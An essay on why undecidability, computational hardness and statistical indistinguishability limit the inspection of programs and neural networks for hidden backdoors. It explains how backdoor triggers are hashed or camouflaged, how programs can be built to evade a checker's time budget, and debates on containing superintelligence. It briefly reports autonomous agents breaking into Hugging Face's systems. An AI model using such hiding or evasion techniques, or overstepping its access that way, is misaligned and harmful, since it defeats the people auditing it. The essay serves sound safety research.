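# Undecidability, computational hardness and information-theoretic hiding as limits on inspecting AI-made artifacts

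## What an inspection has to decide, and three ways it can fail

Before relying on a program, neural network or chip that someone else made, people usually want it examined. Mathematics limits what any such examination can establish. The oldest of these limits dates from the 1930s, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no general method can answer certain questions about computations. Others come from cryptography and statistics, and some are only months old. People who work on AI safety cite these limits because AI systems now write programs for others to run, and the recipients want to know whether those programs contain anything nobody asked for.

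The *artifact* is the finished thing that the maker hands over: source code, a compiled program, a trained network, a chip design or a build plan. The *inspector* is whoever examines it, human or machine. An *audit* is the whole organised examination, including any demands the auditors make of the maker. *Hidden functionality* is behaviour that the maker put into the artifact, or knows to be in it, and that the recipient neither asked for nor heard about. A *backdoor*, the most familiar kind, is hidden functionality that a secret input switches on.

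Backdoors in ordinary software are uncommon but well documented. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a paper on catching them before release, describes cases in the PHP programming language, two file servers and XZ Utils, a compression tool. The XZ backdoor was in thousands of projects but became active only when OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, used it.

### Four questions about one program

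Suppose a program approves or refuses payments. Each request contains a payer, a payee, an amount and a 64-bit reference number, and the program refuses any amount over the payer's limit. The maker has added one exception, which approves a payment of any amount if the reference number equals a secret value. In the *plain version*, the secret value appears in the code as a constant, in a line that compares it with the reference number.

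An inspector might want to know four things about this program: whether it contains hidden functionality (existence), which inputs trigger that functionality (trigger), what it does once triggered (effect), and whether the maker knew it was there (knowledge). In most of the interesting cases, answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The plain version is an exception, because a single suspicious line settles the first three and is strong evidence that the maker knew.

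What the maker knew is the easiest question to separate from the others. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors by automated testing, counts forgotten debugging access among the backdoors that vendors ship, even though it may have been left there without any intent to harm. Conversely, *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a security report from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes "bugdoors", deliberate holes that pass for ordinary programming mistakes. Two programmers could deliver identical files, one through carelessness and the other on purpose, so no study of the file can distinguish the two cases. Investigators have to look at other evidence, such as whether an attacker had hijacked the account that submitted the change.

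In a useful variant of the trigger question, the inspector sees a particular input as it arrives and decides whether it is the trigger, instead of having to name the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task because it can be feasible when detecting a backdoor from the model alone is not.

Existence and effect mostly concern *semantic properties*, which depend only on what a program does, such as whether it approves some payment over the limit. Whether it contains a comparison with a 64-bit constant is instead a property of its text, which a text search can check. By Rice's theorem, no method can correctly decide a semantic property for every program, unless all programs have it or none do. Knowledge is a fact about the maker, not the program. Since the definition of hidden functionality includes what the maker put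 in or knew, an inspector who has only the artifact can at most establish that it does something unrequested.

### What the inspector gets to see

With *black-box access* the inspector can run the artifact on chosen inputs but cannot look inside. This is close to useless for the payment program, because a billion tests with random reference numbers have about a one in 18 billion chance of hitting the secret value. With *white-box access* the inspector receives the full description, such as all the code or weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network). One reading of the code is enough for the plain version of the payment program.

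*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes several levels of access between black-box and white-box, such as access to some of a network's internal signals. It also adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the system. This information matters for the knowledge question, which the artifact alone does not settle.

Actual audits can fall short of even black-box access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only outside investigation after autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers worked for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved.

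Access is also only one of an auditor's resources, along with the number of queries and the size of the network that does the auditing. Goyal and colleagues varied all three and measured how well the audit went. More queries and more computing power helped most in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, while access to the model's internals was decisive in catching a developer who reported the model's response to a different input. An auditor can therefore substitute one resource for another, up to a point. But the makers of those models had not designed them around the auditor's method. A maker who does so may be able to make the test results look the same with and without a backdoor, and then no amount of computing power can make up for the missing evidence.

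### Efficient methods and hard problems

An *algorithm* is a procedure specified fully enough for a machine to follow. Theorists call an algorithm *efficient*, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of its input. School multiplication is efficient because it takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives a fastest method for finding the prime factors of an n-digit number that takes roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n steps, which grows too fast to count as efficient.

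Aaronson concedes that the definition classes a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps as inefficient and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps as efficient, even though the first would be faster for most purposes. Theorists keep the definition because it barely depends on which machine runs the algorithm, and because polynomial-time algorithms have usually turned out to be practical.

The payment program has this weakness. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible reference numbers. A machine that tries a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all, but a million such machines would need about five hours. An inspector with enough machines can therefore find the 64-bit secret by brute force, though the same search would be infeasible for a 256-bit secret. The cryptographic theorems apply to a family of programs, one for each secret length n, for which the inspector's work grows faster than any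 polynomial in n. The 64-bit program stands in for that family.

Now suppose the maker removes the secret value from the code and stores only its *hash*, the output of a one-way function. Such a function is quick to compute, but given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm finds an input that produces that output, except with tiny probability. In this *hashed version*, the program hashes every incoming reference number and compares the result with the stored hash. A reader of the code can see that the extra branch exists and that it approves everything, but can't tell which value triggers it without the *backdoor key*, the secret information that lets its holder use the backdoor.

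All this depends on the hash being one-way. That is a *hardness assumption*, an unproved but much-tested claim that some problem has no efficient solution. Cryptography can't avoid such assumptions, because no cryptographic task is possible unless one-way functions exist, as Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity*.

To show that the trigger is hard to find because the hash is hard to invert, we need a *reduction*, a way of turning one problem into another so that solving the new problem also solves the old one. If we are given the hash of an unknown random value, we can paste it into the payment program as the stored constant. Anyone who then finds the trigger has inverted the hash, so finding the trigger is at least as hard as inverting the hash. The reduction has to go in this direction, because showing that a hash-inverter could find the trigger would prove only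 that finding the trigger is no harder than inverting the hash.

A maker who wants to hide something in a program needs a problem with *average-case hardness*, meaning that every efficient method fails on almost all instances drawn from a stated distribution. *Worst-case hardness* means only that every efficient method fails on some instances, perhaps rare ones, so the secret in the program could still be easy to find. Bogdanov and Trevisan require failure on only a noticeable share of instances for average-case hardness, and they describe results that amplify this mild hardness into a stronger form.

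Undecidability results describe the worst case, which may be far from typical. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, generated 2.2 million random small programs and checked whether each one ever performed a forbidden operation. Among the programs whose behaviour he could settle, running each one for 128 steps caught every violation. Programs written to defeat a given checker did so every time, unless the checker ran them for the whole time allowance. The random programs are weak evidence of what an AI system would write, but the results separate the worry that typical programs are hard to check from the worry that a program can be designed to evade its checker, which a theorem about all programs does not do.

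### Code that looks honest

An inspector who can read the hashed version can still reject it because of the branch. The *camouflaged version* has no such branch, and its code looks exactly like honest code. That comparison requires specifying the *honest process*, the procedure the maker would have used to produce a clean artifact. For example, odd-looking numbers in a network are suspicious only if honest training wouldn't produce them.

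This is easier to picture when a trained network makes the decision than when a dozen handwritten payment rules do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside firm. The firm later sells customers a slight change to their application that guarantees approval. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if classifiers from the ordinary training procedure and classifiers from the backdooring procedure are *computationally indistinguishable*, meaning that no efficient test can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing, although a slow one might. In the paper's white-box constructions, the firm runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

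A stronger requirement is that two distributions be *statistically indistinguishable*, meaning that no test, however much computation it uses, does much better than guessing. Equivalently, their total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 that determines how well the best possible test can do on one sample, is very small. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) achieves statistical indistinguishability for a class of networks. The backdoor gives the maker pairs of distant inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of the class also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. An inspector with unlimited time could find a pair by exhaustive search, and so determine whether a backdoor exists in the loose sense, what triggers it and what it does, but would still learn almost nothing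 about whether the maker already had such a pair.

### Three claims that are easy to swap

"No method works on every program" means that each method gives a wrong answer, or never answers, on at least one program. A different method may handle that program correctly. For any single program, either the method that always answers "clean" or the one that always answers "tampered" is right, even if nobody knows which. So undecidability alone can't show that a particular payment program is impossible to inspect.

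The claim "No efficient method works on a random program from this maker" reverses the order. The maker first settles on one way of generating programs, and those programs defeat every efficient method almost every time. This is a much more serious problem for an inspector facing one delivery from one supplier, but the claim depends on a hardness assumption and doesn't rule out slow methods.

The claim "No test of any kind works on this evidence" covers slow methods too and needs no hardness assumption, but it applies only to that evidence. Even the cleverest tester will almost certainly learn nothing from a billion black-box tests of the plain version, but would see everything with a glance at the code. Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves both kinds of barrier separately for black-box testing. One follows from the number of queries alone, while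 the other assumes a type of one-way function that is easy to invert with a secret key.

Whether an inspector can detect a backdoor can depend on who chooses what, and when. In the game that Christiano and colleagues analyse, the attacker knows the inspector's strategy but must commit to an original function before the trigger is chosen at random. That restriction makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the original function after seeing the trigger, they could pass off the removal of an old backdoor as the insertion of a new one, and for some very simple classes of function no inspection strategy would do better than random guessing.

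| Limit | Who is limited | Over which cases | On what assumption | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | Every algorithm that must always answer and always be right, however slow | All programs in a general-purpose language; each method fails on at least one | No unproved assumption, but programs must have no bound on time or memory | A bound on time or memory, a restricted language, permission to answer "don't know", or a rule that makers supply proofs |
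| Cryptographic hiding | Every efficient inspector without the backdoor key | Almost all artifacts drawn from one maker's distribution | A hardness assumption, such as the existence of one-way functions | The key, an efficient solution to the underlying problem, a secret short enough for brute force, or control over the maker's random choices |
| Information-theoretic hiding | Every inspector, whatever the computing power | The evidence in hand: a set of test results, or an artifact from one of two nearly identical distributions | No hardness assumption, but the evidence must look nearly the same either way | More or different evidence: further tests, white-box access, or records of how the maker produced the artifact |

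## Undecidability: why no checker is right about every program

The *halting problem* is to find one algorithm that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the program ever stops on that input. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is *undecidable* if, as here, no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

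Suppose an algorithm D is claimed to predict, for any program and input, whether the program stops or runs forever. A program is a piece of text, so it can take its own text as input. Using D, we can write a program G that reads the text of any program and checks what D predicts for that program running on its own text. G loops forever if D predicts "stops", and stops if D predicts "runs forever". When G runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about this case. The same construction works for every candidate for D.

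One half of the problem is easier, because anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop. A set is *confirmable* if some algorithm eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The set of runs that stop is confirmable, but the set of runs that go on forever is not. If it were, we could start both algorithms on any run, wait for one to accept, and so solve the halting problem.

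### Rice's theorem and its proof

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers semantic properties, which depend only on which inputs a program answers and what answers it gives. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which turns any checker for the property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a program that never answers anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" swapped.) Some other program, Q, has the property. For any program M and any input w, we can write a combined program that runs M on w, discards the result,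 and then treats its own input exactly as Q would. If M stops on w, the combined program gives the same answers as Q, so it has the property. If M runs forever, the combined program never answers, so it lacks the property. A checker that was right about every combined program would therefore reveal whether M stops on w, for every M and w.

In the payment example, the property might be "approves some payment over the payer's limit". The combined program runs M on w and then approves whatever request it received, so it has this property if and only if M stops on w.

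Nothing in this program is hidden. An inspector who reads it sees an arbitrary computation followed by an instruction to approve everything, and would refuse it on sight. The only undecidable question is whether the computation ends. Rice's theorem limits checkers that must give a correct verdict on every program, including programs that no sensible customer would accept, but it doesn't give a dishonest maker a method of disguise.

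The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or questions about what a program does in a fixed number of steps. For example, we can find out whether a program stops within five steps by running it for five steps.

### Virus scanners

This limit also applies to antivirus software, as the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s using the same trick. For any virus detector, he described a program that runs the detector on the program's own text and spreads only if the detector classifies it as "not a virus". If the detector flags the program, it never spreads and the alarm was false, but if the detector passes the program, it spreads and the detector has missed a virus.

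Cohen's argument uses a different program for each detector. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), David Chess and Steve White of IBM described a single virus that no detector classifies correctly in all its forms. The virus runs one part of its own code to decide whether to spread, and each time it spreads, it replaces that part with a random program. Any detector could be that random program, so for every detector, some form of the virus does the opposite of the detector's verdict. Chess and White showed that this holds even if the detector is allowed to give any answer about programs carrying other viruses.

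Both results assume that the detector must never flag a harmless program. They don't apply to a scanner that may raise false alarms, though these would annoy some customers. Also, for any particular infected file, some detector gives the right answer.

### One program at a time

People often overlook that last point. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* concluded that one AI agent could not reliably learn anything important from another's source code. Commenters replied that anybody can prove that the program "return 0" stops, and that in languages such as Coq every program that passes the type checker must stop.

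Undecidability never concerns a single program, so for a single program the question is whether anyone can prove it safe, and sometimes nobody can. Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His program checks each even number from 4 up and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, which was still an open question when he published the example in November 2026.

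Testing has not settled whether this program ever misbehaves. Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps, enough to check every even number up to 2,000,004, and it did nothing wrong. Mathematicians have found no counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture below 4 × 10¹⁸. For comparison, he wrote a similar program around the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and it misbehaved at step 1,001. A long enough run would find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture if one exists, but no run can show that none does, so an inspector who wants to be certain that the program never misbehaves needs a proof of the conjecture.

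A given set of axioms can't prove every safe program safe. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it includes ordinary arithmetic and a machine can list its axioms. A program that searches such a system for a contradiction, and misbehaves only if it finds one, is therefore safe, but the system can't prove that it is. A stronger system may be able to, but there will be another safe program that the stronger system can't prove safe.

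The set of programs that people can certify also grows over time. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers that a program could check one number at a time. Until recently, nobody could certify a program that ran this check and misbehaved only if it found a counterexample. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof developed with the company's AI model Claude, and the next day the communities around the proof checker Lean confirmed it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the proof runs to about 17 million lines and Alpöge does not yet understand all of it. An inspector can still rely on the proof to certify the program.

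### What finite evidence can confirm

No checker can give a correct yes or no for every program, so a natural fallback is to let a checker answer only when it has proof. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that works this way, with one set of rules for admitting programs and another for refusing them. Every verdict needs a *certificate*, which is finite evidence that a mechanical check can verify. The check must always finish, but the search for a certificate may go on forever.

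Such a rulebook can cover a set of programs if and only if the set is confirmable. If a rulebook covers the set, the gatekeeper can confirm that a program belongs to it by trying every possible certificate in turn until one passes. Conversely, if the set is confirmable, some algorithm eventually accepts every program in it, and the number of steps the algorithm takes to accept a program can serve as that program's certificate.

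Pérez-Acle applies this to three requirements. A safe program never performs a forbidden operation. A confidential program publishes the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it holds. The observer sees these values but not their timing. A responsive program eventually answers every request.

| Requirement | Can evidence always confirm a violation? | Can evidence always confirm compliance? |
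|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes, by giving the step at which it happens | No |
| Publish the same values whichever secret the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The first row follows from the construction in Rice's proof. A program that runs M on w and then performs the forbidden operation is safe exactly if M never halts on w, and no algorithm can confirm that for every M.

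Confidentiality is harder to check because a program can leak a secret by producing no output. Suppose a program publishes a zero immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs M on w and publishes the zero only when M stops. If M never stops, the two outputs differ and the secret leaks, but an observer waiting for the zero can't distinguish this from a long delay. Compliance is no easier to confirm. A program that runs M on w and then publishes the secret keeps it confidential only if M never stops, which the observer again can't confirm by waiting.

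There is also no checker that can always confirm that a program answers every request, or always confirm that it doesn't. A program can handle request number n by running M on w for n steps, then looping forever if M has stopped and replying otherwise. It answers every request exactly if M never stops, which no checker can confirm in general. If a program instead replies only after M has finished, it fails to answer exactly when M never stops, so no checker can always confirm that failure.

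Pérez-Acle also works out which requirements on visible behaviour can, in general, be confirmed by evidence. These are the requirements that a program can be shown to meet from a finite record of events, whatever it does later, provided a machine can list the records that suffice. A record can show that a program has performed a forbidden operation, but a record without that operation doesn't show that the program will never perform it, since it may do so at the next step. He therefore advises people who write requirements to ask for something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

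The absence of hidden functionality is usually harder to confirm than its presence. If the payment program approves some payment over the limit, an inspector with unlimited time can confirm this by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer runs. But no method can confirm the absence of such approvals for every program that never makes one.

Pérez-Acle calls a rulebook *sound* if it never certifies a program wrongly, and shows that any sound rulebook for safe programs, with a checker n bits long, omits a safe program of about n bits. The omitted program contains a copy of the checker and searches for a certificate of its own safety. If it finds one, it performs a forbidden operation. A sound rulebook can't contain such a certificate, because the program would then be unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program never performs the forbidden operation and is safe but uncertified.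 Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker.

If we add the omitted program to the rulebook as a special case, the enlarged rulebook omits another one. The rulebook always omits infinitely many safe programs, since otherwise we could complete it with a finite list of special cases. This does little harm to someone buying software, because the program in the proof only searches for its own certificate, and nobody needs it. The theorem gives no estimate of how many useful programs a good rulebook would reject.

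### Random programs and designed ones

Pérez-Acle's random programs give some idea of how often the difficulty arises by chance. He generated 200,000 programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple machine with three number registers. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps caught every known violation.

An 8-step test caught every unsafe program at the shortest length but missed 30.2% of those at the longest. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed only two programs in the whole collection. The typical unsafe program broke the rule within its first six steps.

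Longer runs didn't fix one kind of error in the confidentiality tests. Even with 4,096 steps, the test wrongly marked 5,434 compliant programs as non-compliant. Each program published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so at any moment one output was ahead of the other.

Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction adversarial, not typical, because it arises in deliberately designed programs. One of his designs counts down from a chosen number d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3, so a programmer who knows how long a test runs can choose d large enough that the operation happens after the test ends. Anyone who reads the code can see the countdown, so the program defeats the test without exploiting undecidability.

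These figures are weak evidence about backdoors, however, because the simulation ran each program on only one fixed input in the safety test and two in the confidentiality test. The payment program stops quickly on every request, and only one reference number triggers the exception, so longer runs on the same few inputs would never find it.

### A system that can run any program

Several authors have argued from these theorems that nobody can verify advanced AI. Each argument needs a step from "no method works for every program" to "no method works for this system". Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, take the step by assuming that the system can itself run every program. Their argument has four premises:

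1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D that describes the state of the world, and R can simulate any program on any input.
2. The language of R includes at least one operation that harms humans.
3. To contain the machine means to block R whenever it would harm humans and to allow it otherwise.
4. No algorithm can decide, for every R and D, whether R will harm humans when it runs on D.

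They conclude that containment is impossible. The fourth premise is a theorem, and they prove it in the same way as Rice's theorem. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and harms humans once the computation finishes, so predicting whether the program will cause harm would solve the halting problem.

The following month, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the argument to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, even though particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, have proofs. Engineers likewise want to know about particular programs, and they have proved, for instance, that an operating system correctly implements its design.

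That reply isn't enough by itself, because of the first premise. If a single program accepts other programs as input, the question of which of its infinitely many inputs lead to harm can also be undecidable. CSER recognises this and rejects the premise, arguing that a system could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary subroutines, and that its designers could build it not to run them. CSER adds that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but people choose what to compute for reasons.

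Even if we grant the first premise, the argument has a gap, because simulating a program is different from letting it act. Suppose the payment program includes an interpreter that runs any script a customer supplies, but every payment still passes through a separate limit check that scripts can't alter. Nobody can predict what every script will do, yet we can prove briefly that no script can break the limit. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they treat the arbitrary computation in their proof as harmless because it is isolated from the world. If simulated programs have access to the harmful operation, the auditor's question is easy to answer. Some input makes the machine harmful, because the input can be a program that immediately performs that operation.

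The same objection applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026), which argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Even if a system is unpredictable in many respects, it may still be possible to prove that it always follows a particular rule.

The third premise is also stricter than most people would want. It requires the controller to allow every harmless run, so a controller that sometimes blocks one doesn't count as containing the machine. Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that in practice we would have to accept some positive rate of error. But a cautious controller can be designed so that its only errors are blocking harmless runs. It is harder to say how much useful work such a controller would block, and undecidability doesn't settle that question.

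Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs could help with problems like epidemics or climate change, and they use busy beavers to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyse. A busy beaver is a simple machine that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. When the paper was written, the behaviour of about 40 five-state machines was still unknown. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. No single method works for machines of every size, but people settled all the five-state machines by combining several methods and analysing the hardest machines individually.

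Programs can be so complex that nobody foresees their consequences, and CSER counts this as a major source of risk. But this is a problem of effort and understanding, and better tools may reduce it.

### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no verifier works for every AI model. They conclude that developers should build models from a finite set of components already proven to have the desired property. If the allowed ways of combining the components preserve that property, everything built from them has it too.

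Melo and colleagues assume that a *judge* already exists, meaning a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Most neural networks perform a fixed number of arithmetic operations per input, so they always stop. If the input is L bits long, a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each input and its output to the judge. This makes it decidable whether the network ever produces an unacceptable output, though Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required is impractical. As a less demanding alternative, they suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with an approved default. This works even if the model contains a backdoor, as long as the judge rejects the bad output. Such a judge is easy to write for a rule like "no payment over the limit" but very hard to write for "no harm to anyone".

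Guaranteed halting is not enough to make a system's other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it is. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample, a program that takes a number n, runs a given program M on a given input w for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, but it outputs 0 for every n exactly when M never stops on w, so no algorithm can decide, for all programs of this kind, whether the output is always 0. In the neural network example, the fixed input length matters as much as the halting, because it leaves only finitely many cases to check.

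Melo and colleagues point out that the problem comes back once a model runs in a loop. An AI agent may call a language model repeatedly, and the whole process may never end even though each call does. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for this case. Their robots sense and act in endless cycles, each of which finishes within a fixed time. A robot can still sit idle while it simulates a few steps of a program M in each cycle, then start to misbehave if M ever stops. A checker would have to solve the halting problem to decide whether such robots behave properly.

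The theorem assumes that the robots can carry out unlimited computation, either on board or by handing it to an outside machine. It also assumes that idling beforehand can't repair a violation of the property. Most safety rules meet this condition. For example, a robot that breaks the traffic rules still breaks them if it was parked for an hour first. Limiting the time for each response therefore doesn't remove undecidability, but limiting the length of the whole run does if the inputs are also limited.

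Melo and colleagues propose limits of this kind, including a counter that shuts the agent down after a fixed number of steps and an objective in which a growing penalty for elapsed time eventually outweighs any reward, so that the agent prefers to stop. The counter is the stronger proposal because, if it is outside the agent's control, it works whatever the agent is trying to do. The time penalty works only if the agent pursues the objective its developers wrote down, which is one of the things an inspector wants to find out.

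Of the arguments about AI here, the one by Melo and colleagues best handles the step from "every program" to "this system", because it changes which systems the checker has to deal with. If a system halts, a method can answer the inspector's question, at least in principle. Melo and colleagues also say clearly that a system that halts may still be a bad one.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita thinks this escape fails and offers two arguments. The first uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a checker could, in principle, verify one system on one fixed finite machine by exhaustive search. But he argues that a system that modifies itself may end up in a configuration nobody checked, that we therefore need a guarantee covering all finite configurations,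 and that Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for providing one.

This again draws a conclusion about one case from a result about all cases. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every statement, but a particular statement may have an easy proof. For example, if a program checks that the amount is within the limit immediately before every payment, and nothing can bypass that check, the limit holds however much memory the machine has.

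Gumbau Mezquita's second argument concerns self-modification. He considers a rule that turns each program into a successor whose behaviour depends only on the behaviour of the original. The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. It also turns the program that never answers, which counts as unsafe, into another unsafe program. He asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe.

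No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor have the same status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because this is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack. For example, the program that never answers has it, but the safe program that the rule makes unsafe does not.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that even if we know the present system is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be. On his view, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour could have a lasting certificate, and such a system would no longer be general. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is "safe" if it answers on every input, and the rule produces a successor that answers on no input except possibly 0, so no successor is ever safe. Once we know that the present program is safe, an algorithm that always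 outputs "no" is correct about the next one. The undecidability in the theorem comes entirely from not knowing whether the present program is safe.

A weaker conclusion would follow if a system's successor were whatever program it outputs when given input 0. A system that is safe today could output any program at all, so no algorithm can predict the successor's safety for every safe system. Unrestricted self-modification therefore brings back the original problem, but this is a result about a whole class of systems, and the designer of one system can choose how it changes. For example, the payment program could revise its fraud-scoring rules every month, forever, without changing the final limit check. Its behaviour would keep changing, but one proof would cover every future version.

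A more ambitious design would let the system replace any part of itself, but only with a successor that comes with a proof that it is safe and follows the same replacement policy. If the first version is safe, so is every later one. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar design in which the system must prove that an action is safe before taking it, and objects that it would block harmless actions whose proofs are too complex. Such blocking could make a system that changes often much less useful, but it doesn't make certification impossible.

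He also argues that we can't solve the problem by having one general AI system supervise another, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as expressive as the system it supervises, and so would need its own supervisor, and so on. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out unaided whether an arbitrary system is safe, but it isn't true of one that only checks proofs. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to develop their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the programs that checked it could not have found it.

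## Finite artifacts: questions that can be answered but may cost too much

Real artifacts are finite, so the undecidability theorems do not apply to most questions about them. If a server stops the payment program after a million steps, or a trained network takes inputs of a fixed length, an inspector can in principle try every case.

A limit on memory is enough to make questions about a program's behavior answerable, even without a limit on time. A program with m bits of memory, including its position in the code, has at most 2ᵐ configurations. If it receives no further input and makes no random choices, it must repeat a configuration within 2ᵐ steps. From then on it repeats the same loop and does nothing new.

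Checking every possible input can take too long. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, takes five numbers as input. At 32 bits each, that makes about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need more than 10³¹ years. Existing tools still routinely prove properties of these networks, because they don't try the inputs one at a time. So it matters how often a method better than brute force exists.

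### Checking a program within a time budget

For programs with a time limit, Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct method is much faster than brute force on every program. Suppose a checker always correctly determines whether a program performs a forbidden operation within its first T steps. As with Cohen's virus, we can write a program that runs this checker on the program's own code, with the same T, and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. A verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act within T steps would be wrong, so an always-correct checker must take about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another.

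The program that forces all this work is short. It contains the checker, some fixed instructions and the number T, which takes only about log₂ T bits to write. Doubling T adds one bit to the program and doubles the checker's work. This result doesn't depend on a hardness assumption.

Pérez-Acle also ran the construction against eight checkers, with budgets (T) from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated the program for half the budget and returned its verdict at step T/2 + 1. The program then performed the forbidden operation at step T/2 + 3. Only the checker that simulated the whole budget was ever right about the program written against it.

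A scan that is never wrong and always gives an answer therefore can't, in the worst case, be much faster than running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. Faster scans must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer. The Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe.

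The number of safe programs such a policy rejects depends on how good the analysis is. Pérez-Acle enumerated every machine of a simple kind with three to five states and applied about the crudest rule possible, which accepts a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation. The rule never accepted an unsafe machine, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe three-state machines and 47.3% of the safe five-state ones.

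He extends the budget theorem to memory by setting T to 2ᵐ, the most steps a program with m bits of memory can run without repeating a state. An always-correct checker for this budget needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some program whose length is proportional to m. With 300 bits of memory, which is less than 40 bytes, that is about 10⁹⁰ steps.

A program's length is different from the memory it uses. The hard program has to run the checker, which may take far more than m bits of memory. For programs that do run in m bits of memory, the theorem implies only that an always-correct checker needs roughly m bits of memory too. The budget theorem doesn't show that the checker also needs 2ᵐ steps. Showing that would prove that P differs from PSPACE, meaning that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no efficient solution. Gumbau Mezquita classes checking one fixed finite system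 as PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

This gives a dishonest maker little help. The program that defeats a checker contains a copy of that checker and visibly waits for its result, and a different checker may classify the program correctly.

### How hard networks are to check

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in the class, because an efficient algorithm for any one of them would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe no such algorithm exists.

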